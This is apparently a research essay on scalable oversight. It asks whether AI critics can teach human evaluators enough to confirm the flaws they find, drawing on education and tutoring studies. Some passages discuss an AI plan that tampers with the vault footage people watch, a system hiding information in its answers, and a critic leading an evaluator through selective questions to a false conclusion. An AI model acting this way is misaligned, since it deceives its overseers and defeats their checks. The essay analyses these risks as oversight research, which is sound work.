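Even if both sides want the explanation to succeed, they may be right to stop early, because each failed attempt is evidence that they share less knowledge than they had hoped.

Suppose that *N* is 1,000, and that the two sides think it equally likely that they share 99 concepts or none. A successful explanation is worth the effort of 100 attempts, so another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1%. The first attempt has a chance of about 5%. After ten failures the chance falls to 2.6%, and after 21 it is just below 1%, so they should stop. If they do share 99 concepts, there is an 11% chance that they will fail 21 times and give up on an explanation that was possible.

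The two sides would decide differently if they were certain that they shared 99 concepts. Each failure would then make the next attempt more likely to succeed, because fewer unshared concepts would remain. Truong and colleagues simulated intermediate cases with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of ten. When the two sides were fairly sure of the overlap, the value of continuing rose and then fell. When they were less sure, it fell from the start. A critic that knows something about the evaluator's background therefore has a shorter search and a better reason to continue.

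Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because it cannot explain itself in time. They regard trust as an inferior substitute for an explanation, since someone who accepts a claim on trust can't adapt it to a new case or explain it to others. They suggest that AI systems earn trust through records of reliability that people can verify independently. Such a record would give evaluators better reason to defer to an AI critic, but reliability on flaws that people could check may not extend to flaws they can't.

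### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The calculation assumes that every concept connects directly to every other, so once the explainer finds any shared concept, the target is one step away. Real knowledge has fewer direct connections. A doctor's understanding of second opinions is a good start for explaining why a program combines many decision trees, but it is many steps from the mathematics of how the trees are built.

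In a sparse network, the explainer can move only between neighbouring concepts, so a poor first choice can send it in the wrong direction. Truong and colleagues therefore say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of explanation. They also assume that the listener accepts a long connecting path as readily as a short one. This makes no difference when every path has one step, but in a sparse network it ignores inferential distance entirely. If an explainer has a 63% chance of finding a shared concept in time, and a 60% chance of then leading the listener through ten steps, it will succeed only 38% of the time.

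The assumption that one shared concept is enough also makes explanation look easier than it is. To confirm the joint-aspiration flaw, an evaluator needs both an idea from statistics and a fact about medical practice.

Random search, on the other hand, makes explanation look harder than it is. A critic can guess that an adult understands percentages, and it can ask questions. If each of 1,000 concepts required the one before it, ten yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the most advanced concept the listener knows, because each question halves the remaining possibilities. Knowledge is never that orderly, but in mathematics it is probably closer to a strict sequence than to a random order.

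Some of these assumptions make explanation harder and others make it easier, so the numbers are not predictions about real critics, and the result isn't a general lower bound on difficulty. It shows that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest and share some knowledge. How often it would fail depends on how much they share and how well the explainer searches, and the calculation doesn't establish either.

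The formula also implies that explainers who know more take longer if the overlap stays the same, but a system that has learned more will usually have more knowledge in common with its listener too. Truong and colleagues are also too optimistic when they say that machines can articulate tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could detect some flaws without explaining them.

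### When the missing concept is one that no human has

All of this assumes that the two sides can find some knowledge they share. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers AI systems that rely on knowledge no human has. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by watching a prediction of what the camera will show. A plan might corrupt the vault's computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't understand, and the predicted footage would still show the diamond in place.

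One strategy in the report is for AI assistants to propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people understand enough to recognise tampering. People could then label examples of it, and developers could use the labels to train the system to report what is really happening. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do this as well as they can.

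The report's first objection is about cost. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the result. Science produces knowledge that people can understand, and there is no reason to expect both processes to produce the same knowledge at the same cost. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than one that only predicts its shape. According to the report, a solution should add little to the cost of training, because developers who pay much more may lose out to those who don't. The objection doesn't show that people can't learn the material, and a government or company might accept a much higher cost for a few important decisions.

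The next strategy in the report is meant to avoid this drawback by searching directly for the set of beliefs that would let people make the best predictions. The objection is "ontology mismatch", where an ontology is the set of basic concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. People think in terms of diamonds and robbers. If a system instead recorded what occupies each point in space, people could still translate its description easily by looking for the points the diamond occupies. But in the worst case, the best system uses none of the familiar concepts, and nobody knows how to translate between its concepts and people's. People could then use it to predict the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

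Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest, as a partial reply, that understanding a finished system may be much quicker than discovering everything it knows from scratch. They imagine aliens giving humanity the program that simulates our universe. People could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar objects, and the right match might "click into place" within a few years. But people would need a way to tell a correct match from one that only seems right, and the report doesn't give a general method for this.

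It is also a worst-case argument. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The centre, which published the original report, wanted a method for which it could think of no counterexample.

One of the prize-winning entries, *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, would make the system base its predictions on its answers to questions posed in human terms. If the answers only reflected what people would believe, they would leave out information, and the predictions would get worse. The main objection is that the system could hide the missing information in details of the answers that mean nothing to a human reader. Forcing it to use human concepts might also worsen its predictions.

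For some decisions, the evaluator may not need to understand the unfamiliar concept. The vault's owner can understand that the footage is false without understanding the physics behind the trick. An evaluator can also understand a critic's claim that a bridge will crack under a certain load, even if they can't follow the reason. But if the evaluator can't test the claim, they can accept it only by deferring to the critic.

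People can also learn new concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that AI systems have and people lack, and cites chess concepts that grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a full translation of the system's concepts would remove the ambiguity in people's feedback, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce such a translation.

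Familiar words can also mislead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an AI system might explain itself using the nearest human concepts and so misrepresent its reasons. If a critic explained the hospital study's flaw with the familiar idea that hospital patients are sicker than other people, it would teach the evaluator the wrong lesson.

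Ontology mismatch is probably a less immediate problem for critics that learned mainly from human writing, since they should share many concepts with their evaluators. These critics still have to work out which concepts a particular evaluator knows.

### Misjudging what others find hard

People who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it, which is called the curse of knowledge. In teaching, it leads experts to overlook what novices find hard, a tendency called the expert blind spot. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) describes how experts reconstruct polished solutions that leave out hesitation, misconceptions and partial understanding. It found the same pattern in language models told to reason like novices.

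*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that experts leave things out when they explain their own work. The experiment compared two sets of advice on how to respond to a child's mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had developed one by interviewing four expert tutors. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the other from 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' actual replies.

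People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Without advice, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.43 points with the advice from the interviews and disappeared with GPT-4o's advice.

However, GPT-4o's advice did better because it led to more caring replies, and it didn't make them significantly more useful. GPT-4o had made encouragement an explicit step, while the interview-based advice listed it as one option among many. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and the experiment did not measure whether any pupil learned more. The experts had underemphasized encouragement even though they gave it in practice, but this doesn't show that they misjudged which ideas were hard.

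Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, directly tested how well AI systems judge how difficult questions are for people. They gave 21 language models 4,183 exam questions with the correct answers, and compared the models' difficulty estimates with ratings based on real test-takers. The table shows the rank correlations between the two, where 1 means the rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

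| Exam | Average of all models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The models tended to underestimate how hard questions were for people, and their estimates agreed more with each other than with the human results. Their own performance was also a poor guide to human difficulty. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

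Telling a model to act as a weak student barely changed how well it did. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 94.6% to 93.9%. When Li and colleagues averaged its difficulty estimates across several such roles, the overall correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out, not to better imitation of students.

More capable models were not always worse judges. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, but Llama2-7B, one of the weakest models, scored only 0.04. Li and colleagues gave the models only simple instructions and no examples of real students' mistakes, so the results don't show how well a model could do with better information.

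A different method estimated question difficulty much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils. The models answered as whole classes of imaginary pupils at four ability levels, and the researchers counted how many got each question right. The correlations with real pupils' success rates reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in the three grades tested. Asking the models directly for a difficulty estimate worked poorly.

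Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were worse at mathematics often imitated pupils better, but weakness alone can't explain this. The smaller Llama model answered 81% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the largest Gemma model's 83%, but simulated much less realistic classes.

Predicting how many people will get a question wrong is also easier than predicting why. According to *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026), language models imitating students tend to get unrealistically many answers right, and their wrong answers often don't reflect the misconceptions real students hold. A critic needs to know about such misconceptions, because an evaluator who has never heard of an idea needs a different explanation from one who has misunderstood it. *ELI-Why* (2025) points out that language models give everyone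 much the same explanation by default.

Explainers may do better with evidence about the particular learners. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), researchers gave a language model quiz questions, students' common wrong answers, an expert's explanation and lecture transcripts. Experts rated 93.8% of the misconceptions it identified as "Excellent". The expert blind spot may have affected these ratings too, so checking the misconceptions with the students themselves would be a stronger test. Before explaining anything, a critic could gather similar evidence by asking the evaluator to judge the disputed passage and give reasons. It could then start its explanation where those reasons first go wrong.

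## Does receiving an explanation produce understanding?

An explanation that starts in the right place can still teach the listener little. Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl, who study learning from examples, titled a 2008 article *Why instructional explanations often do not work*. An instructional explanation is one that learners get from a teacher, textbook or program rather than work out for themselves. An explanatory critique is also an instructional explanation, but the learner has to judge whether it is true.

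### Small gains from added explanations

In 2010, Wittwer and Renkl pooled 21 experiments on worked examples, which are problems printed together with their solutions. They asked how much more people learn when the examples come with explanations. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, report the results as effect sizes, where the difference between two groups' average scores is divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely learners' scores vary):

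effect size = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

The overall effect was 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average learner past about six more people in a group of 100. The effect was 0.22 in mathematics and unclear in science and other subjects. The effect on conceptual knowledge was larger, at 0.36, which would move an average learner past about 14 more people.

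These figures may understate what an explanation could do for an evaluator. The learners in the experiments already had a full solution, so the figures measure only what the explanation added to it. An evaluator who has been told only that hospital patients are the wrong sample has much less to learn from. Confirming a deep flaw also tends to require conceptual knowledge, where the gain was largest.

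Explanations helped more when the comparison group was not prompted to explain the examples to themselves. Learners' prior knowledge also matters. In an experiment by Renkl, student teachers learning probability could press a button for an explanation. The button improved their results on problems unlike the ones they had studied, and mostly those who knew little at the start used it. Kulgemeyer, a researcher in physics education, argues that explanations can succeed if the explainer finds out what the listener understands and adapts to it.

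### What tutors say and what students learn

Tutors are well placed to find and correct a student's misconceptions, since they have one student and can ask questions. Recordings show that they often don't. Michelene Chi searched 2,592 lines of transcript from one physics student's tutoring for seven misconceptions. The student overcame only two, one after a hint and the other after the tutor answered a question. On one problem the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor ignored it five times. The tutor preferred to follow his own plan and often gave long explanations unrelated to the misconceptions. This was only one student, though the tutor considered himself a professional.

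*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) then examined whether students learn because of what the tutor says, what they say themselves, or the exchange between the two. In its first study, students read a text about the heart with a tutor's help. According to VanLehn et al. (2007), the students who took a larger part in the conversation scored much better on the test afterwards. That doesn't show that talking helped them, because students who understand more also have more to say.

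In the second study, Chi and colleagues told the tutors to give no explanations or feedback, and to prompt the students instead, for example by asking them to say more. The students learned as much as those whose tutors had been free to explain. Chi and colleagues attribute this to longer and deeper exchanges, and to the students making more effort to read the text.

The text affects how far the result extends to critics, because the students could find the missing facts by reading it. Those who read poorly learned less that way. So the study shows only that students can do without a tutor's explanation when they can get the information from another source. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers also had prompts, which were research questions from GPT-4, but they had to search the internet for the answers, and the prompts didn't help them.

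### Explaining after the learner gets stuck

Timing may determine whether a tutor's explanation helps. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analysed about 125 hours of conversation between two experienced tutors and 42 university students who were solving five physics problems. They divided the conversations into episodes in which the student and tutor used or discussed a single principle, such as the rule that a taut string pulls on whatever it is attached to. Test questions about individual principles showed which ones each student had learned.

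The researchers then looked for what set the successful episodes apart. Students seldom learned a principle unless they had reached an impasse, meaning they had made a mistake or got stuck. Without an impasse, it made no difference how the tutor explained the principle. After an impasse, explanations were sometimes associated with learning, but the kind of explanation varied by principle.

Students did not get stuck at random, so other differences between the episodes could explain some of this. They had also studied the material earlier in the semester, and someone who partly knows a principle may learn from a mistake that would only confuse a complete beginner.

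*Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse?* (2008) provides firmer, experimental evidence. All the participants read the same explanation, but some received it with a passage pointing out a conflict between the text and what students tend to believe. These participants remembered more correct information, solved more new problems and had fewer wrong ideas afterwards.

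Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin (2004) obtained a similar result with ninth-grade algebra students, who either tried to invent a statistical method or learned one from the teacher and practised it. The inventing group mostly failed to find the standard method, but they did better than the taught group when the test included a worked example. Without the example they had no advantage, so the failed attempt seems mainly to have prepared them to learn from the solution.

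### Working out the reasons oneself

Self-explanation means explaining new material to oneself instead of only reading or hearing an explanation. In 2018, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons, covering 5,917 participants, between people who were told or prompted to self-explain and people who were not. The average effect was 0.55. Self-explanation also did better than an explanation supplied by someone else, by 0.35.

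Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks these results down. The effect was 0.79 for people studying a text and 0.36 for people studying worked examples. Asking learners to explain what a concept means had an effect of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for asking them to justify someone else's decision. Asking them to predict the next step and give a reason had the largest effect, 1.37, but that figure comes from a single study.

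Part of the benefit could come from the extra time that people usually spend on the material when they write explanations. But when Hausmann and VanLehn (2007) had some students explain examples and others paraphrase a ready-made explanation, those who produced their own explanations learned more. Lee and Anderson, who describe the experiment, attribute such results to people's general tendency to remember what they generate better than what they are given.

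In *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, Schworm and Renkl tested the effects of writing and receiving explanations on a task that resembles an evaluator's. They used a program to teach 80 student teachers to tell well-designed worked examples from badly designed ones. The four groups of 20 differed in whether participants had to write down why one example was better than another, and in whether they could press a button to get the program's explanation. In the test, participants picked out good examples, including some from a subject the program had not covered, and then designed their own.

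| | Test score out of 34 | Minutes spent | How much they felt they had learned (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.4 | 24 | 3.6 |
| Explanations available | 22.8 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Wrote their own reasons | 25.8 | 47 | 4.0 |
| Both | 23.9 | 50 | 3.8 |

The explanations were better than nothing, but they lowered the scores of people who also wrote their own reasons. Those people wrote less when the answer was available, and averaged about 17 points instead of 20. The participants who only had the explanations felt they had learned the most, although they scored three points below those who only wrote.

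Writing took 17 minutes longer. Schworm and Renkl don't think the extra time explains the result, because within each group the people who spent longer did not score significantly higher. An evaluator with many claims to judge would still need the extra time.

Explanations hurt here, while the worked example helped Schwartz and Martin's students a lot, most likely because of when the answer came. Schworm and Renkl's participants could listen to the answer while they were still supposed to be thinking of one, whereas Schwartz and Martin's students saw the solution only after they had tried. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested the order separately.

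Self-explanation also has limits that matter for evaluators:

- The gains may not last. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests given immediately, but much less evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay.
- It may add little to a good example. The education blog Learning and the Brain describes a meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics in which students did not benefit from having to explain as well. The researchers suspected that the students' existing knowledge was often wrong.
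- People can talk themselves into a mistake. Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz (2009) asked children to explain their own predictions about an experiment, many of which were wrong. These children then made worse use of the evidence than children who had not explained anything.
- People can also take a rule too far. When Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked adults to explain why items belonged to a category, they became more likely to overlook the exceptions. An evaluator could do the same with the lesson of the hospital study.

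### Learning from AI advice

All of this research concerns people who were trying to learn, whereas an evaluator is trying to reach a verdict and may learn nothing in the process. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this possibility in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), with three experiments in which participants made decisions about nutrition and received advice that appeared to come from an AI system.

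In one experiment, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better decisions than people without help, but they didn't learn. In another, they chose first and then saw the recommendation and explanation, and again they decided better without learning. Participants decided better and also learned only when they received the explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer from it.

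This is the most relevant evidence so far because an AI critic normally gives both a verdict and the reasons for it. It also suggests that making people commit to an answer first isn't enough. If the verdict comes with the reasons, people can adopt it and skip the reasons.

A critic that writes only when it has found a flaw would have trouble withholding its verdict, because any comment lets the evaluator guess that there is a flaw. Developers could avoid this by having the critic ask evaluators the same kind of questions about sound passages.

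Explanations may also teach more when they contrast the AI system's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such explanations in an experiment with 628 people. Participants' own skill improved more than with explanations that only justified the system's choice, and the decisions they made with the system's help were no less accurate. This fits the earlier finding that people learned more from the same explanation when it came with a warning about what they were likely to get wrong.

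### Two versions of the hospital critique

A critic could use these findings to write about the hospital study in either of two ways. It could tell the evaluator the whole argument, from the admission rule to the gap between 10% and 100%. Or it could make the evaluator predict the rates first. The study prints its own rates, so the critic needs new numbers that the evaluator can't copy:

> In another town, 20% of people have A whether or not they have B. Its hospital admits everyone who has A or B, and nobody else. What share of the patients with B have A, and what share of the patients without B do? Write down both numbers and your reasons before you open the answer.

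The answer would follow on a separate page:

> The shares are 20% and 100%. If you wrote 20% for both, it may help to consider why the hospital admitted a patient who does not have B, and then to look again at the rates in the study.

The version that gives the explanation is quicker, and most evaluators will probably follow it and agree. They may also overestimate how much they have understood, as Schworm and Renkl's participants did. The explanation should work best for someone who has already noticed the 100% and wondered how it came about, because that person is at an impasse when they receive it. For everyone else, the evidence suggests a small gain at most when they judge the joint-aspiration study without help.

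The version that asks for predictions should teach more. An evaluator who writes 20% twice finds out that their picture of the hospital is missing something before reading what it is. Those who write 20% and 100% have already worked out the reason. But the critic must give the answer afterwards, or some evaluators will be left defending a wrong prediction. It should probably also ask about the arthritis clinic, where the ratio is correct, so that evaluators don't learn to distrust every clinic.

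Asking for a prediction is useful only if the evaluator has the facts it depends on. An evaluator can work out the hospital rates from the admission rule, but can't infer from general principles that rheumatologists perform more joint aspirations than family doctors. For the joint-aspiration study, the critic would have to state that fact and then ask how it affects the sample. In harder cases the evaluator might need so many facts first that asking for a prediction would be little different from teaching a course.

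These are extrapolations, since nobody in the experiments was judging a critic's claim about a deep flaw. A more basic problem is that nearly all of this research measured how well people learn correct material from honest teachers. More learning therefore always counted as success, but an evaluator who learns more from a false critique will judge worse.

It isn't clear which version would be safer in that case. Working out the rates might expose a false critique, because the evaluator's own numbers would contradict it. But the critic chooses the questions and the facts that go with them. It could leave out how the arthritis clinic selects its patients and lead the evaluator step by step to conclude that the clinic's ratio is wrong, without ever stating that conclusion. The evaluator might then defend the mistake more firmly than if the critic had asserted it, because the reasoning would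 be their own. To find out, researchers would have to measure evaluators' discrimination with each version.

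## How long does it take to teach someone the missing knowledge?

An evaluator who has to work out an answer before reading it needs more time than one who is told the answer. Tutoring research offers two kinds of evidence about how long teaching takes. Trials compare how much people learn in a fixed period with and without a tutor, and records from practice software show how many attempts people need before they can use an idea reliably.

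### Bloom's two standard deviations

In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class. A gain that large would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above 98% of it. Bloom called the search for group teaching that works as well as tutoring the "2 sigma problem", after the symbol for a standard deviation.

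Later estimates were much lower. In a 2011 review of tutoring experiments, Kurt VanLehn put the effect of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations, enough to lift the average pupil above 79% of an untutored class. Computer programs that gave feedback on each step of a solution did almost as well, at 0.76. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials with schoolchildren and found an effect of 0.37, which lifts the average pupil above 64%. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken combined 265 trials in 2024. In the trials that most resembled large American programmes and used standardised tests, the effect was only a third to a half as large as across all 265.

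One reason for the fall is that Bloom's tutored pupils also had to pass a test on each unit before they could move on. Bloom reported that full-sized classes with a similar rule did one standard deviation better than ordinary classes, so the rule may account for much of the tutored pupils' gain. VanLehn noted that the pass mark was also higher for the tutored pupils than for the classes with the similar rule.

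The tests also changed. The experiments Bloom relied on lasted about three weeks and ended with a test on what the pupils had just studied, while a standardised test covers a great deal that a tutor never taught. Large programmes also have to hire many tutors and fit sessions into a school day, which makes it harder to keep the quality of tutoring high.

Effect sizes from different tests are hard to compare. If a tutor raises scores by five points, the effect size is 1.0 when the standard deviation is five points and 0.5 when it is ten, even though the pupils learned the same amount.

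Teaching by an AI critic would resemble Bloom's experiments more than a school programme, because the critic teaches a few ideas and the evaluator uses them immediately. The larger estimates may therefore be a fair guide to how well an evaluator would do on the flaw the critic has just explained, though they are a much less reliable guide to how well the evaluator would do on the next one.

Bloom's figure is still a common benchmark for AI tutors. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy educators report that students who used their chatbot scored higher than those who did not, and that those who used it most did best. The difference was not statistically significant, and more motivated students may have used the chatbot more.

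### Trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials avoid that problem. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 students on a Harvard physics course. One group took one week's lesson in class and the next week's at home with the AI tutor, and the other group did the reverse. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports a preliminary analysis in which students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor. They scored an average of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They also needed less time with the AI tutor, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*.

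This result is impressive because the class used a well-tested form of active learning rather than a plain lecture. But Kestin and his colleagues had planned each lesson and written detailed instructions for the tutor, and a critic that has just found a flaw has no such lesson plan. The trial covered only two lessons, and its design doesn't separate the effect of the AI tutor from that of working alone at one's own pace.

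Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed in 2025 that an AI tutor can also harm learning. They ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

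*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites this kind of harm as a reason to steer pupils' conversations with chatbots towards reasoning rather than collecting answers. The hints prevented the harm, but a 127% improvement during practice left no measurable gain once the AI was gone. An evaluator's performance with the critic's explanation on the screen could likewise overstate what the evaluator has learned.

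A trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi can show how quickly the benefit of help shrinks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, who used Eedi's mathematics platform in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it, but they sent 76% of the drafts with at most two characters changed.

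| Help after a mistake | Same question right on second try | First question on next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93% | 66% |

Tutored pupils beat pupils who were given a hint by more than 25 points on the question they had just discussed. On the next topic, their advantage was 5 points with a human tutor and 10 with LearnLM. Some drop in the advantage was to be expected because the next topic was new material. Ten points is an effect size of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

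In the trial, LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, which a critic would usually have to work out for itself. When the human supervisors edited its drafts, they most often did so to change the pace, because pupils who already had the answer lost patience with further questions. An evaluator with a deadline may well lose patience too.

AI systems can also help people teach. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 783 tutors an AI tool that suggested replies during online mathematics sessions. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6, and the trial lasted about seven weeks. Pupils passed the end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor did not. For the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it.

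Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in end-of-year scores. The trial was unlikely to detect one, because pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise those scores by 0.024 standard deviations, a tiny effect compared with Bloom's. It is much easier to help pupils pass a test on today's lesson than to improve their general ability in mathematics.

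AI systems can sometimes teach without a conversation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, researchers gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% without help. The gains from ChatGPT's hints and the human tutors' hints were not statistically significantly different.

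*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a 2026 review, covers three randomised trials with 281 medical students. In one trial, students did about as well with an AI tutor as with a human expert, and in another they did better with the AI tutor. The students were practising movements, so the results may not extend to following an argument.

Another 2026 report, *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, shows why an effect size should be reported with a measure of uncertainty. Medical students in Sri Lanka whose tutors guided their use of AI improved more than a comparison group, with an effect size of 0.36, close to the average for school tutoring. But the median score in both groups rose from 4 to 7, the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had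 not assigned students at random.

Together, the trials suggest that an AI system can teach prepared material about as well as a human tutor. They don't show how long someone needs to master an idea, because an effect size only measures the difference between two groups after the same lessons.

### Seven attempts for each piece of knowledge

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of learning speed. It uses 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners who used practice software in mathematics, science and language courses, from primary school to college.

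The researchers divided each course into knowledge components, which are single facts, concepts or skills that someone can learn and be tested on separately. A component can be very narrow. A pupil can get 2 × 8 − 30 right by working from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so multiplying in the second problem may count as a separate component.

Each attempt at a task that needs a component, followed by feedback, is one opportunity to learn it. Koedinger and colleagues modelled the chance of a correct answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

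log-odds of a correct answer = starting knowledge + learning rate × opportunities so far

The full model also adjusts the starting knowledge and the learning rate for each learner and each component. The typical learner began practice at 65% correct, or 0.64 in log-odds, even though most had already attended a lecture or read about the material. Each opportunity added about 0.09, which is 2 to 3 percentage points at that level. The researchers defined mastery as 80% correct, or 1.39 in log-odds, so:

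opportunities needed = (1.39 − starting knowledge) / learning rate

With the typical values, this comes to about eight. When the researchers did the calculation separately for each of the 27 datasets, the median was 7.24. The mean was higher, at 12.27, because learners in some datasets needed far more practice.

Learners differed mainly in how much they knew at the start. Those at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 opportunities to reach mastery, while those at the 75th needed fewer than 4. Learners at the same percentiles of learning rate needed 7.9 and 6.9, a difference of only one.

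Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern in six mathematics topics with more than 15,000 pupils. All three work for Carnegie Learning, whose software the pupils used. The average learning rates were higher than in the original study. Applying the formula above to their averages gives about eight opportunities for the slowest topic and none for the easiest, in which the average pupil was already past 80%. Seven opportunities is therefore typical for a course, but the number varies.

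Learning through practice can also be much slower. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, pupils in China who practised musical pitches started at 66% correct, almost exactly where Koedinger's learners did, but had reached only 73% by the thirtieth attempt.

The evidence that everyone learns at nearly the same speed is weaker than the evidence that people start with different amounts of knowledge. Learners at the 25th percentile for speed gained 1.7 percentage points per practice opportunity, and those at the 75th percentile gained 2.6. The difference is less than one point, but it means the faster learners gained about 50% more each time. The estimated spread in learning rates also depends heavily on which practice attempts are included in the model.

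Skycak also objects, in *Critique of Paper*, that the software starts counting only after the lecture or reading. If one student learns a great deal from the lecture and another learns almost nothing, the model can give both the same learning rate and record the difference as starting knowledge. This is especially relevant to critics because an explanatory critique serves the same purpose as the lecture. The study therefore can't show how much people differ in what they learn from an explanation, and some of the apparent advantage of a better background may be an ability to learn from explanations.

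### An illustrative time budget

The following calculation uses these figures to illustrate how long a critic would need to teach an evaluator, and is not a forecast. It assumes that each opportunity takes one minute, although Koedinger and colleagues counted opportunities, not minutes. The middle column uses seven opportunities per component, and the others use the figures for learners with more and less starting knowledge.

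| Missing components | Good background (3.66 each) | Typical (7 each) | Weak background (13.13 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 minutes | 35 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 50 | 3 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | 11 hours |
| 500 | 31 hours | 58 hours | 109 hours |

Five components can be taught within a single review. The contractors who checked ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT took about 50 minutes per review, so teaching them five components would have left 15 minutes for the code. Teaching fifty components would take most of a working day, and teaching five hundred would take a week and a half of full-time study. Nobody will spend that long on one flaw unless a great deal depends on it.

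The easiest way to save time is to teach only what the flaw requires. For the joint-aspiration study, that is one idea from statistics and one fact about medical practice. At seven minutes each, they would take 14 minutes. This is probably too much, because the evaluator can look up the fact and keep it in view, so there is little reason to practise it seven times.

An evaluator who is taught so little is less likely to notice if the critic has left out something that counts against its claim.

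Choosing the right evaluator could save even more. In the illustration, moving from a weak background to a good one cuts the time by almost three quarters, while choosing a faster learner saves only about one opportunity in eight. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* supports putting background ahead of learning speed. In more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course, students differed greatly in what they knew at the start, but their preparation in mathematics made almost no difference to how fast they then learned. A critic could ask several possible evaluators a few questions and send the claim to the one with the least left to learn. People with the right background may be scarce, though, and may already have more claims than they have time to judge.

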